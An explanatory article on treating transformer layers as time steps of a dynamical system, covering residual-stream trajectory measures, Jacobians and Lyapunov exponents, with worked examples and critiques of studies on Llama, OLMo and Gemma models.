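# Dynamical-systems methods for comparing layer-wise computation in neural networks across task conditions

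## Layers as time steps, and what it means to compare two conditions

Dynamical-systems methods for comparing layer-wise computation are ways to study how a deep neural network's internal representation of an input changes from one layer to the next, and whether it changes differently for different kinds of input. A dynamical system consists of a state and a rule that turns the current state into the next one. The state of a pendulum is its angle and speed, and the rule comes from Newton's laws. In a deep network, the state is the representation, a long list of numbers, and each layer is the rule for one time step.

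Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, took the idea of treating layers as time steps partly from neuroscience, where researchers describe the joint activity of many neurons as a single point that moves over time. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) argued that existing methods had given only fragmentary insight into language models, and proposed following the whole state through the layers instead. A typical question is whether a model adding two numbers goes through a process that is absent when it copies one of them. Most of the evidence so far comes from language models with up to about 8 billion parameters.

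### Hidden states and the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Every layer then produces a new vector for every token. A token's vector after layer l is its hidden state, written h(l), and the sequence of hidden states from the first layer to the last is a trajectory. Fernando and Guitchounts studied Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. Each layer consists of attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token alone. They recorded the state before each of these two parts, so one input gave them 64 successive points in 4,096-dimensional space.

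A transformer layer does not replace the hidden state it receives. It computes a correction and adds it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l))

The running sum is called the residual stream, a term associated with *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The layer map F_l takes h(l) to h(l+1). It equals the identity (the function that returns its input unchanged) plus the correction f_l, so a layer whose correction is zero leaves the hidden state unchanged.

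### Why the update looks like a step of a differential equation

An ordinary differential equation, dz/dt = f(z, t), gives a velocity for every position z and time t. Euler's method approximates the resulting path with short straight steps. Each step lasts a short time s and uses the velocity at its starting point, so z(t+s) ≈ z(t) + s·f(z(t), t). The method then recalculates the velocity for the next step.

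If dz/dt = −z and z starts at 1, the exact value of z at t = 1 is 0.368. Euler's method gives 0.349 with ten steps of size 0.1, 0.25 with two steps of size 0.5, and 0 with a single step of size 1. The residual update has exactly the form of an Euler step of size 1, and this example shows how inaccurate a step of that size can be.

Researchers first worked out the connection for residual networks, or ResNets, which came from image recognition. The mathematician Weinan E (2017), in *A Proposal on Machine Learning via Dynamical Systems*, treated the residual update as a discretization of dz/dt = f(z, W(t)), where the weights W(t) change with depth. E used this to explain why, in experiments, networks of hundreds or thousands of layers were easiest to train when each layer passed its input along unchanged and added a correction to it. E reasoned that each step has to stay close to the identity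 to keep signals from exploding or vanishing over so many steps. Haber and Ruthotto (2017), in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, put an explicit step size into the update and asked when the forward pass is stable, meaning that it does not greatly amplify small differences between inputs.

In *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018) took the limit of ever more layers and ever smaller steps. They replaced six residual blocks of a small network with a numerical solver that uses an adaptive number of evaluations. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the new network had a test error of 0.42%, compared with 0.41% for the ordinary residual network, and used about a third as many parameters.

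Researchers have since applied this interpretation to transformers. *Layer-Parallel Training for Transformers* (2026) treats the forward pass as Euler's method with step size 1, and uses this to spread the layers over many processors. In *Dynamic System Inspired Continuous Large Language Model for AI4Science Tasks*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treated each attention or feed-forward part of pretrained Qwen3 models as one Euler step, then replaced that step with a finer solver that evaluates the same part four times. Mean accuracy over eight scientific tasks rose from 10.06% to 17.83% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters. However, the converted model had also trained for another 100,000 steps. A fairer comparison is with a control that had the same extra training data and simply repeated each part four times, which reached 12.04%. Pretrained layers can therefore learn to work as the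 velocity field of a differential equation, but Fan and colleagues do not claim that the layers already did so before the extra training.

### Where the analogy is weak

A differential equation needs a velocity that varies smoothly with time, but each layer of a network has its own weights. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) points out that the simplest use of Euler's method corresponds to a restricted network in which all blocks share the same weights. *A Flow Model of Neural Networks* (2017) allows the weights to change from block to block, provided that the correction is small relative to the state and that weights in the same position of neighbouring blocks are close to each other.

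Ordinary training does not guarantee that a residual network's layers approximate the steps of a differential equation. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Sander, Ablin and Peyré, 2022) gives a small counterexample. Suppose each of a network's N layers has a single weight θ and adds θ²/N to the state. If the weights alternate between 1 and −1, every layer adds 1/N and the total is 1. In a continuous version, the weight moves steadily between 1 and −1 from one layer to the next, so θ² averages 1/3 and the total is 1/3, however many layers the network has. The paper also describes a 300-layer network trained to map x to −x²/2, whose trajectories crossed one another. Solutions of a differential equation of this kind cannot cross, because they would have the same velocity at the crossing point and follow the same path from then on.

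Marion, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs*, proved that if the corrections carry a factor of 1/L (where L is the number of layers), the activation function is smooth and the weights initially vary smoothly with depth, then the weights stay smooth during training and the network approximates a differential equation. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a network with the smooth GELU activation that started with the same random weights in each layer kept smooth weights and reached 79.9% test accuracy. The same network with independently drawn initial weights, the more usual choice, ended up with jagged weights and reached 85.7%. They judged smoothness by eye, from plots of randomly chosen weights, but the accuracies count against the idea that good networks approximate differential equations.

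The number of time steps is also small. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) gives a range of 6 to about 100 layers. Much of the classical theory concerns what happens as time goes to infinity, such as which states attract their neighbours or how fast two nearby paths separate in the long run. A hidden state in a 32-layer network takes only 32 steps, so these concepts need versions defined over a finite number of steps.

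Because of attention, a token's next hidden state also depends on the hidden states of the tokens before it, so the full state of the system includes the hidden states of all the tokens. Farid compares the tokens to particles that exert forces on one another. Many studies record only the last token, as Fernando and Guitchounts did, and so capture only part of the state. Two inputs can give that token the same hidden state at one layer and different hidden states at the next, because the earlier tokens differ.

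These objections rule out theorems about smooth flows, but most tools for comparing conditions don't use those theorems. The tools need either differentiable layer maps or states recorded before and after a layer. A discrete-time system with a different rule at each step provides both. E described deep networks as discrete dynamical systems from the start, and remarked that accuracy in approximating the differential equation was not the main concern.

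### Depth, training and generation

A language model changes along three time axes, and the literature uses the same words for all of them. Farid calls them three clocks. In depth, each step is one layer, and the hidden states change while the weights and the input stay fixed. In training, each step is one optimizer update, which changes the weights. In generation, each step is one new token, which the model appends to the text before running again on the longer text.

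The three kinds of time (layers, generated tokens and training steps) are nested. Producing each token takes a complete pass through the layers, and training changes the maps that the layers apply. Any of the three can have unstable points or diverging paths, so it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about another. A model stuck repeating a phrase is looping in generation time, but its hidden state need not cycle from layer to layer. Likewise, "the trajectory of the model" may mean the path of one token's state through 32 layers or the states of successive tokens at a single layer.

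Comparisons of layer-wise computation use depth as the time axis. The network is already trained and the input text is fixed, and the comparison is of how the hidden states change from the first layer to the last.

### Task condition and control condition

To find out how a network carries out some computation, a researcher needs inputs that call for it and inputs that resemble them but do not. These two sets are the task condition and the control condition. Here is a pair of prompts for addition:

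- Task: "Tom had 14 pears and then bought 23 more. The number of pears Tom has now is"
- Control: "Tom had 14 pears and Ann bought 23 more. The number of pears Tom has now is"

The correct continuation is 37 for the task prompt and 14 for the control prompt. The prompts have the same length, contain the same numbers, and end on the same word, so the hidden states at that last word can be compared fairly. Only one word differs, and it determines whether the prompt requires addition. A real experiment would use hundreds of such pairs with other names and numbers, because with a single pair we couldn't tell an effect of addition from an effect of the word "Ann".

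In the control prompt, the model still has to track who owns which pears and copy the 14. A difference between the two conditions therefore reflects addition relative to copying, which is narrower than addition itself. Fernando and Guitchounts used a blunter control, shuffling the tokens in Wikipedia passages except for the marker at the beginning. This keeps each passage's vocabulary but destroys both its grammar and its meaning, so a difference in the hidden states could come from the loss of either.

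### Position, movement and the action of the map

A researcher can ask whether two sets of hidden states lie in different places, whether they move differently from one layer to the next, and whether the layer map acts differently on them. Researchers often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

Position covers the average and spread of each set at a single layer, and whether a flat boundary can separate the two sets. Some difference in position is almost certain, since the inputs differ by at least a word and the hidden states carry information about words. Movement covers the length and direction of the step h(l+1) − h(l). The action of the map covers how a layer changes small differences between states, including whether it pushes nearby states from the same condition apart or pulls them together, and in which directions.

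Two conditions can differ in position and movement even when a layer acts on both in the same way. Suppose the layer doubles its input, F(x) = 2x, and the task states lie around 1 and the control states around 3. The task states move by about 1 and the control states by about 3, but the layer doubles the distances within both sets. Conversely, if a layer spreads one set out and squeezes the other while both stay centred on the same point, their average positions and movements match even though the layer acts on them in opposite ways.

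Of the three, the action of the map is closest to what people usually mean when they ask whether a network "computes differently", but it is also the hardest to measure. The recorded states give the positions directly, whereas the map's action has to be calculated from the network or estimated from many pairs of successive states.

### Eigenvalues and singular values

For small differences, a smooth layer map behaves approximately like multiplication by a matrix. Two sets of numbers summarize what a matrix does.

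An eigenvector v of a matrix A is a direction that A does not turn, and its eigenvalue λ is the factor by which A stretches it, so Av = λv. Applying A ten times multiplies v by λ¹⁰, so a difference along v grows if λ is larger than 1 in size and shrinks if it is smaller. Some matrices, such as rotations, turn every direction in the plane and have complex eigenvalues. The size of a complex eigenvalue is the growth factor per step, and its angle is the amount of turning per step.

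Haber and Ruthotto illustrated this with three networks acting on points in the plane, each made of ten identical layers with step size 0.1. They chose weight matrices with different eigenvalues for each network. When both eigenvalues were 2, two points that started close together near the origin moved off in opposite directions. When both were −2, all the points moved towards the origin and the differences between them shrank. When the eigenvalues were i and −i, the points circled the origin and kept their distances.

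These are the eigenvalues of the correction. The layer map adds the identity to the correction, which raises each eigenvalue by 1, so near the origin the layer maps have eigenvalues 1.2, 0.8, and 1 ± 0.1i. In a residual network, the neutral eigenvalue for a layer map is therefore 1, because the layer leaves a direction with that eigenvalue unchanged.

A matrix maps a circle of radius 1 to an ellipse, and the matrix's singular values are half the lengths of the ellipse's axes. The largest singular value is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector in one application.

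For some matrices the singular values equal the sizes of the eigenvalues, but for others they differ widely. The matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.4) has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.4, so repeated multiplication eventually shrinks every vector. Its singular values, however, are about 2.10 and 0.10, and some vectors grow before they shrink. Starting from the vector (0, 1), of length 1, repeated multiplication gives vectors of length 2.04, 1.81, 1.22, 0.74 and 0.42. This growth occurs because the eigenvectors, (1, 0) and (20, −1), point in almost the same direction. The vector (0, 1) is a small difference between two long vectors along these directions, which shrink at unequal rates and stop cancelling. A matrix without a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another is called non-normal. Only non-normal matrices can produce temporary growth when all their eigenvalues are smaller than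 1 in size.

The distinction between eigenvalues and singular values matters more in a network than in a system that repeats the same step. Eigenvalues describe the effect of applying one matrix repeatedly, but a hidden state passes through each layer once and then enters a different one. Singular values measure how much a layer, or a whole stack of layers, can amplify its input. They don't capture rotation, so eigenvalues are still useful for that. An eigenvalue compares the input direction with the output direction, which makes sense only if both use the same coordinates. In the residual stream they do, because every layer adds its output to the same vector.

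### A circle rotated by 30 or by 60 degrees

In a toy example, the hidden states of twelve inputs start as points on a circle of radius 1, one every 30 degrees. Each layer rotates the points by 30 degrees in the task condition and by 60 degrees in the control condition. Both conditions occupy the same twelve positions after every layer, because each rotation moves every point onto a spot that another point has just left. The two conditions therefore have the same average, spread, and set of distances between points at every layer.

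Individual inputs reach quite different states in the two conditions. An input that starts at (1, 0) is at (0, 1) after three layers in the task condition, but at (−1, 0) in the control condition. We can detect this difference only if we know which state follows which.

| | Task: 30 degrees per layer | Control: 60 degrees per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Places occupied after each layer | the same twelve points | the same twelve points |
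| Length of each step | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Singular values of the layer map | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Eigenvalues of the layer map | 0.87 ± 0.50i | 0.50 ± 0.87i |

Studying the dynamics can reveal differences that comparing each layer separately misses. In this example, the separate comparisons show no difference between the conditions, however many inputs are used. The singular values are also the same, because a rotation doesn't stretch anything. The eigenvalues differ, and their angles are the rotation angles of 30 and 60 degrees.

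The example omits how a layer can turn one set of points further than the other when both conditions run through the same weights. The layer's input must differ between conditions, either in a third coordinate of the hidden state or in another token that the layer attends to. Comparing positions with this difference included would show that the conditions are separated, but not that one set turns twice as fast as the other.

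Now suppose the task condition rotates states by 30 degrees anticlockwise and the control condition rotates them by 30 degrees clockwise. The two conditions occupy the same places, as before, and now their step lengths and eigenvalues also match. But the maps differ, because the task map sends (1, 0) to (0.87, 0.50) and the control map sends it to (0.87, −0.50). Flipping the vertical axis turns each map into the other. Before measuring any distance between the maps, the researcher has to choose whether to count them as different computations or as the same computation in different coordinates.

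## Measuring the path of a hidden state through the layers

The simplest way to compare two conditions is to record each input's hidden states and describe the path they trace through the layers. A researcher calculates a geometric measure for every input at every layer, then compares the values for the task prompts with those for their controls. This requires no derivatives and no fitted model of the layers.

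### Four measures and a worked example

Let h(0) be the vector that enters the first layer, h(L) the state after the last layer, and d(l) = h(l+1) − h(l) the step between two successive states. The norm of a vector v, written ‖v‖, is its length. Four measures cover most of what researchers report:

- Relative step length, ‖d(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖, is the length of a step as a fraction of the state it starts from.
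- Cosine similarity of successive states, h(l)·h(l+1) / (‖h(l)‖ ‖h(l+1)‖), is 1 when the two states point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
- The turning angle is the angle between d(l−1) and d(l). It is 0° when the path goes straight on and 180° when it doubles back.
- Net displacement, ‖h(L) − h(0)‖, is the straight-line distance from start to end. Dividing it by the arc length, which is the sum of all the step lengths, gives 1 for a straight path and less for a winding one.

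Suppose a hidden state with two coordinates moves from (1, 0) to (1, 2), then to (4, 2) and finally to (4, 6).

| | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step d(l) | (0, 2) | (3, 0) | (0, 4) |
| Step length | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Norm of the state before the step | 1 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| Relative step length | 2.00 | 1.34 | 0.89 |
| Cosine similarity of successive states | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
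| Turning angle | – | 90° | 90° |

The net displacement is 6.71 and the arc length is 9, a ratio of 0.75. The path speeds up in absolute terms, since the steps double in length, but it slows down relative to the size of the state, since the relative step length shrinks by more than half. Successive states point in increasingly similar directions, although the path makes a right-angled turn each time.

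### Why the growth of the residual stream matters

The conflict in the example arises because the norm of the state grows, as it also does in real residual streams. When a layer adds a correction f to a state h, the squared norm becomes ‖h‖² + 2h·f + ‖f‖². *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that even a correction at right angles to the state makes the state longer. The growth would stop only if corrections consistently pointed against the state, which is unlikely in a space of thousands of dimensions.

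Growth in the hidden state's norm can by itself produce trends that look like findings. For example, a 32-layer network could start with a state of norm 1 and add, at each layer, a step of length 1 at right angles to the initial state and all earlier steps. The relative step length would then fall from 1 at the first layer to 0.18 at the last, and the cosine similarity between successive states would rise from 0.71 to 0.98, even though every layer contributes equally.

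The norm of the hidden state can grow faster than this in trained networks. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that the norm in GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model, rose by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or roughly fivefold in total. The first token of a text was an exception because its norm made a huge jump in the early layers. In some other models, the norm fell across some of the layers.

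The choice between raw and relative step length can therefore reverse a conclusion. Fernando and Guitchounts found that raw steps in Llama 3.1 8B were fairly constant in the early layers and grew later, most steeply in the last third of the network, which they describe as acceleration. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured relative steps in Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems. These steps dropped sharply around the middle of the network and stayed small until the last few layers, where they grew again, so they describe the second half of the network as contributing much less than the first. Although the two studies used different models and texts, the worked example shows that both patterns can occur in the same network.

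Before a hidden state enters attention or the feed-forward network, a normalisation step rescales it to a standard size. Doubling a state therefore barely changes the layer's correction but halves the relative step length. A common remedy is to divide every state by its norm before measuring the path, so that only changes of direction remain.

Normalising the states changes the turning angles as well as the step lengths. In the worked example, the normalised steps have lengths 1.05, 0.63 and 0.51, and the turning angles become 167° and 176° instead of 90°. The path now seems to go back and forth because normalised states in two dimensions lie on a circle and can only move one way or the other along it. With thousands of dimensions, a path can move in many more directions, but its turning angles still depend on whether the researcher normalised the states first.

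Normalising also discards a state's length, which may matter because a correction of a given size changes the direction of a longer state less. *LayerRoPE* (2026) examined 16 pretrained language models and concluded that the growth in length reflects a learned code for depth. The code lies in the norm weights, the factors that multiply each coordinate after normalisation, which grow and change direction from layer to layer. Each layer therefore receives a rescaled version of the normalised state.

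A difference in hidden-state norm between conditions can distort a comparison of relative step lengths, which are step lengths divided by the norm. If the control states had twice the norm of the task states and the layer added the same update to both, the relative step would be half as long in the control condition. Norm growth that both conditions share has little effect on a comparison at the same layer. It is safest to report the raw step length and the norm alongside their ratio.

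*Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation* (2024) instead divides the changes in length and angle between layers by the overall change from the first state to the last, because an input whose first and last states are far apart naturally has a longer path. This makes inputs more comparable, but it doesn't remove growth with depth, since every step of a path is divided by the same number.

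### Velocity, rotation and displaced states

Fernando and Guitchounts applied several of these measures to the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Attention moved the state less than the feed-forward network did. The cosine similarity of successive states rose with depth, but norm growth alone would also cause this rise. Correlations between the values of individual coordinates at successive recorded points were above 0.8 even in the earliest layers. Steps that are small compared with the state would also produce such high correlations.

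Their most striking result came from plotting each of the 4,096 coordinates against its rate of change and counting the full turns in each curve. The curves averaged 10.74 turns over the 64 recorded points, compared with about zero when they shuffled the layers. They likened these curves to unstable periodic orbits, which are repeating paths that nearby states tend to leave.

The count is weaker evidence than it looks. A value rises when its rate of change is positive and falls when it is negative, so any value that repeatedly goes up and down traces clockwise loops in such a plot. Even a series of random numbers traces these loops. The control's near-zero result suggests that each value kept its original rate of change during the shuffle, so the rates no longer matched the changes between successive values. A stricter control would shuffle the values first and then recalculate the rates.

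They also tested what happens when a hidden state is moved off its normal path. They found the two directions along which the hidden states varied most and laid a grid, typically 10 by 10 points, over the plane they define. They then replaced the state at a chosen layer with each grid point in turn and followed its path through the next 12 attention and feed-forward parts. If the displaced states return to the original path, that path behaves like an attractor, meaning that it draws in nearby states.

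In the shorter version for the 2025 conference on Cognitive Computational Neuroscience, Fernando and Guitchounts reported that states moved at layer 0 or layer 7 tended to return. States moved at later layers also followed a systematic course but did not return. They called this a "preliminary result". In their longer preprint, recovery was most robust at layers 7, 15 and 23, while states moved at layer 0 often ended up far from the original path. The two versions agree about layer 7 but conflict about layer 0 and the middle layers.

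The test used a single short prompt, so it cannot show whether the tendency to return differs between conditions. Each replacement also kept only two coordinates of the plane and set everything else to its average, which is a drastic change. The paper acknowledged that a model might respond differently to subtler changes. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) later used Jacobians to study small changes.

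### Separating valid from invalid answers

*Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara et al., ACL 2026) compares two kinds of input more directly. It adds one candidate answer at a time to multiple-choice and yes/no questions, then tests whether the path of the hidden states can be used to tell whether the answer is correct.

The researchers first tried simple measures, including step length, arc length and the cosine between successive steps, on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B. Step length worked best, but no measure consistently matched the model's own accuracy at choosing the answer, even though they used the correct answers to look for good rules. Results were even less consistent for the Qwen model.

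They then trained an LSTM classifier on the full step vectors, which keep the directions that the simple measures discard. An LSTM is a small neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory. It received the steps of every token through every layer. For comparison, they trained a linear probe on the last token's state at the middle layer. The probe separates correct from incorrect answers with a flat boundary, and it is a static baseline because it uses only the positions of the states.

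The researchers trained each classifier on one dataset and tested it on others, to see whether it had learned something more general than the wording of its training questions. The nine datasets covered school science (ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA), yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), everyday and social reasoning (CommonsenseQA, CosmosQA and SocialIQA), and continuing stories or descriptions (StoryCloze and HellaSwag). With Llama 3.1 8B, the LSTM transferred better than the probe from all eight training sets, by 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points. On new questions from the training dataset, the probe was better in three of the eight cases.

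With Qwen2.5-14B, which the researchers tested on fewer datasets, the LSTM's advantage in transfer ranged from 8.9 to 16.7 points. They also varied the classifier for Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, on datasets other than the training set:

| Classifier and its input | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy | Trained on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, middle layer, last token | 70.5 | 71.0 | 65.1 |
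| LSTM, steps of all tokens and layers | 79.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| LSTM, hidden states of all tokens and layers | 83.6 | 76.6 | 69.9 |
| LSTM, steps of all tokens at the middle layer | 70.4 | 70.8 | – |
| LSTM, steps of the last token at all layers | 73.7 | 76.1 | – |
| Classifier that ignores the order of the steps | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |

Using data from many layers clearly helps. An LSTM restricted to the middle layer did about as well as the probe, but one that followed a single token through all the layers did better. Choosing the best layer in the second half of the network raised the probe's average accuracy over all nine datasets by only 0.9 to 2.1 points, which is not enough to close the gap. The order of the steps seems to matter too, although the classifier that did not use the order also had a different architecture.

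The case for using steps instead of states is weaker. Hidden states transferred better for two of the three training sets, clearly so for ARC-Challenge, while steps transferred much better for the third, OpenBookQA. In a separate toxic-language test, steps transferred better in three of four models. Damirchi and colleagues argue that taking differences between layers removes persistent information about particular words. However, the steps add up to h(L) − h(0), so a classifier with a memory can reconstruct every state minus the starting vector h(0).

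BoolQ also has a large influence on the averages. Without it, the LSTM's advantage over the probe after training on ARC-Challenge falls from 8.8 points to 4.2. The LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge scored 96.9% on BoolQ, while the one trained on BoolQ scored only 85.1%. A shared signature of valid reasoning does not easily explain why training on science questions worked better than training on the target task. The preprint's abstract referred to "geometric invariants" of valid reasoning, which Damirchi and colleagues changed to "structural patterns" in the conference version.

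### Equal distances in different directions

Measures based on lengths and angles within one path do not record which directions in the state space the path uses. Swapping the two coordinates of every state in the worked example gives the path (0, 1), (2, 1), (2, 4), (6, 4). All the norms, step lengths, cosines and turning angles stay the same, and so does the length of the net displacement. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a task path and a control path could match on all these measures while using entirely different directions.

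Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, found a similar pattern in six language models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Marín wrote 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport, and attached a correct or an incorrect one-token answer to each. At every layer, he measured how far the answer had shifted the hidden state from its value for the question alone. This displacement is between two runs at the same layer, not between consecutive layers.

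Correct and incorrect answers shifted the hidden state by almost the same distance. The average ratio of the two distances stayed within 5.5% of 1 at every reported depth, although individual questions varied more. The two shifts differed more in direction, and in the middle of the networks the cosine between them fell to between 0.65 and 0.80, an angle of about 37° to 49°. Comparing distances alone would not have shown most of this difference.

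It is less clear that the difference has to do with correctness, because any two different answer tokens might push the state in different directions. Marín notes that a control with an unrelated token is missing.

Comparing the step vectors themselves would detect the swapped coordinates. One way is to take the cosine between the average task step and the average control step at each layer. But this would still measure only how states move, not how the layer acts on small differences between them.

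## Jacobians of single layers and of the whole stack

The Jacobian of a layer describes how the layer acts on small differences between hidden states. If F is the layer map and h + δ is a state near h, then F(h + δ) is approximately F(h) + Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of F at h. J is a square matrix with one row and one column per hidden-state coordinate. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output coordinate i changes with input coordinate j. A transformer layer adds a correction to its input, so J = I + R, where I is the identity matrix and R is the Jacobian of the correction.

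A layer's Jacobian J depends on the state unless the layer is linear. Suppose a layer maps (x, y) to (x + y², y/2). Then J has rows (1, 2y) and (0, 1/2). If the task states lie near y = 1, two states that differ by 0.01 in y will differ by about 0.02 in x after the layer. If the control states lie near y = 0, the same difference has almost no effect on x. The layer acts differently in the two conditions although its weights are the same.

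Attention makes a token's new state depend on earlier tokens as well as its own previous state, so a transformer layer has a separate Jacobian for each pair of input and output tokens. Many studies use only the Jacobian that relates the last token's state before the layer to its state after it.

### Computing the matrix

Automatic differentiation, the technique that deep-learning software uses for training, computes these derivatives from the network's code. One backward pass through a layer multiplies J by a chosen vector. If that vector picks out a single output coordinate, the result is one row of J. Each pass takes about as much computation as running the layer once or twice.

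When hidden states have 4,096 numbers, computing a layer's full Jacobian takes 4,096 passes through the layer. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 218 million weights, so this requires about 900 billion multiplications for one token. The resulting matrix has 16.8 million entries and takes up 67 megabytes at 32-bit precision. Storing the matrices of all 32 layers for 1,000 inputs would take about 2.1 terabytes, so researchers usually keep averages and summary numbers instead.

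Some summary numbers can be computed without the full matrix. Power iteration, for example, finds the largest singular value. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by J and then by the transpose of J, rescales it to length 1, and repeats. The vector turns towards the input direction that the layer stretches most. Farid used this method on small language models, combining the states of 16 tokens into one vector, which has 8,192 coordinates in the smallest model.

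### Measures of a single matrix

The condition number of a matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. It is 1 when the matrix stretches all directions equally and large when it stretches some directions far more than others.

Henrici's departure from normality compares a matrix's singular values σ with its eigenvalues λ. The sum of σ² is at least the sum of |λ|², with equality only for a normal matrix. The departure is the square root of the difference between the two sums, divided by the square root of the sum of σ², so it lies between 0 and 1.

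Effective rank counts the directions that account for most of a matrix's effect. Dividing each squared singular value σ² by the sum of them all gives its share p, and the effective rank is exp(−Σ p log p). If seven singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is 7.

Fernando and Guitchounts also measure self-alignment, which compares the k input directions that a matrix stretches most with the k output directions it maps them to. Self-alignment is 1 if both sets span the same subspace, and about k/d if they span unrelated subspaces of a d-dimensional space.

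The matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.4), which served earlier as an example of temporary growth, scores very differently from a diagonal matrix with the same eigenvalues:

| | Non-normal matrix | Diagonal matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.5 and 0.4 |
| Singular values | 2.10 and 0.10 | 0.5 and 0.4 |
| Condition number | 22.0 | 1.25 |
| Henrici departure | 0.95 | 0 |
| Effective rank | 1.01 | 1.95 |
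| Self-alignment (k = 1) | 0.17 | 1 |

### Products of Jacobians and Lyapunov exponents

By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a stack of layers is the product of the layers' Jacobians, with the last layer on the left. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent over K layers is the logarithm of the product's largest singular value, divided by K. A positive exponent means some small difference has grown by the end of the K layers, and a negative one means every small difference has shrunk.

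Suppose every layer has the non-normal matrix above as its Jacobian:

| Number of layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value of the product | 2.10 | 1.82 | 1.23 | 0.42 | 0.017 | 0.000000005 |
| Finite-time Lyapunov exponent | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.17 | −0.40 | −0.60 |

The eigenvalues are below 1 from the start, but the exponent is positive for up to three layers. As the number of layers grows, the exponent approaches log 0.5 = −0.69, but it is still noticeably above that after 32 layers. Exponents for two conditions are therefore comparable only if they cover the same layers.

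Researchers first studied these quantities in networks with random weights. As Farid recounts, Poole and colleagues (2016) found two regimes in wide, fully connected networks. Each layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearby inputs by a factor χ, which is the variance of the weights (scaled for network width) times the average squared slope of the activation function. Nearby inputs converge if χ is below 1 and separate if it is above 1. Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) showed that signals travel furthest through the layers near χ = 1, so very deep networks can train only close to that value. Pennington and colleagues (2017) found that training is faster still if all the singular values of the network's input-output Jacobian start close to 1. This theory describes networks before training and does not predict their Jacobians afterwards.

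### From early to late layers in three trained models

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) measured the Jacobians of three trained language models: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. OLMo has as many layers as Llama and hidden states of the same size, while Gemma has 42 layers and hidden states of 2,560 numbers. They measured the Jacobians at the last token of each of 1,000 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. For OLMo, they repeated the measurements with the weights from a third of the way through training and with the random weights from before training. The untrained network has the same architecture as the trained one, so any feature the two share does not depend on training.

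They calculated each Jacobian by passing the last token's state through a copy of the layer with no other tokens present. The token's attention weight is then always 1, whereas in the full model attention is divided among all the tokens in the passage. The matrices are therefore exact derivatives of the layer without its context. They computed condition numbers from the individual matrices, but eigenvalues and self-alignment from the average matrix over the 1,000 passages. Rotations that differ between passages can cancel in that average.

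In Llama, the condition number was about a million in the first five layers, between 100 and 1,000 in the middle layers, and between 100,000 and a million in the last twelve. Self-alignment with k = 64 rose from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. The Henrici departure fell from 0.91 to 0.47. Fernando and Guitchounts describe this as a gradient from rotation in early layers to near-symmetry in late ones.

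The low self-alignment of the early layers means that the directions a layer stretches most come out pointing in different directions. "Rotation" is a misleading word for this, because a pure rotation is a normal matrix with a Henrici departure of 0 and a condition number of 1, while the early-layer Jacobians are far from normal and have high condition numbers.

| | Self-alignment, early layers | Middle layers | Late layers | Effective rank of the whole stack |
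|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 326 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 5.9 |

The untrained network was already nearly symmetric in its middle and late layers. Training made every part of OLMo less symmetric, especially the early and middle layers. The high symmetry in the late layers therefore comes mostly from the architecture.

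The identity matrix in J = I + R explains much of the rise in J's symmetry. When Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted it, the self-alignment of R in Llama stayed below about 0.20 at every layer, while the size of R relative to J (the ratio of their Frobenius norms) fell from 0.96 to 0.52. They write that this rules out the identity as the cause, but R remains far from symmetric throughout, and J becomes more symmetric as the identity makes up more of it.

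Growth in the norm of the hidden state contributes to this. Because of normalisation, doubling a state's length halves the effect of a small change on the correction, and so halves R. If the task states are longer than the control states, that alone will make the task Jacobians look more symmetric.

### A narrow channel through the whole stack

The Jacobian of Llama's last layer had an effective rank of about 436, while the product of all 32 layers' Jacobians had an effective rank of 6.7. On this measure, a small random change to the first layer's input affects the final state almost entirely along about seven directions out of 4,096.

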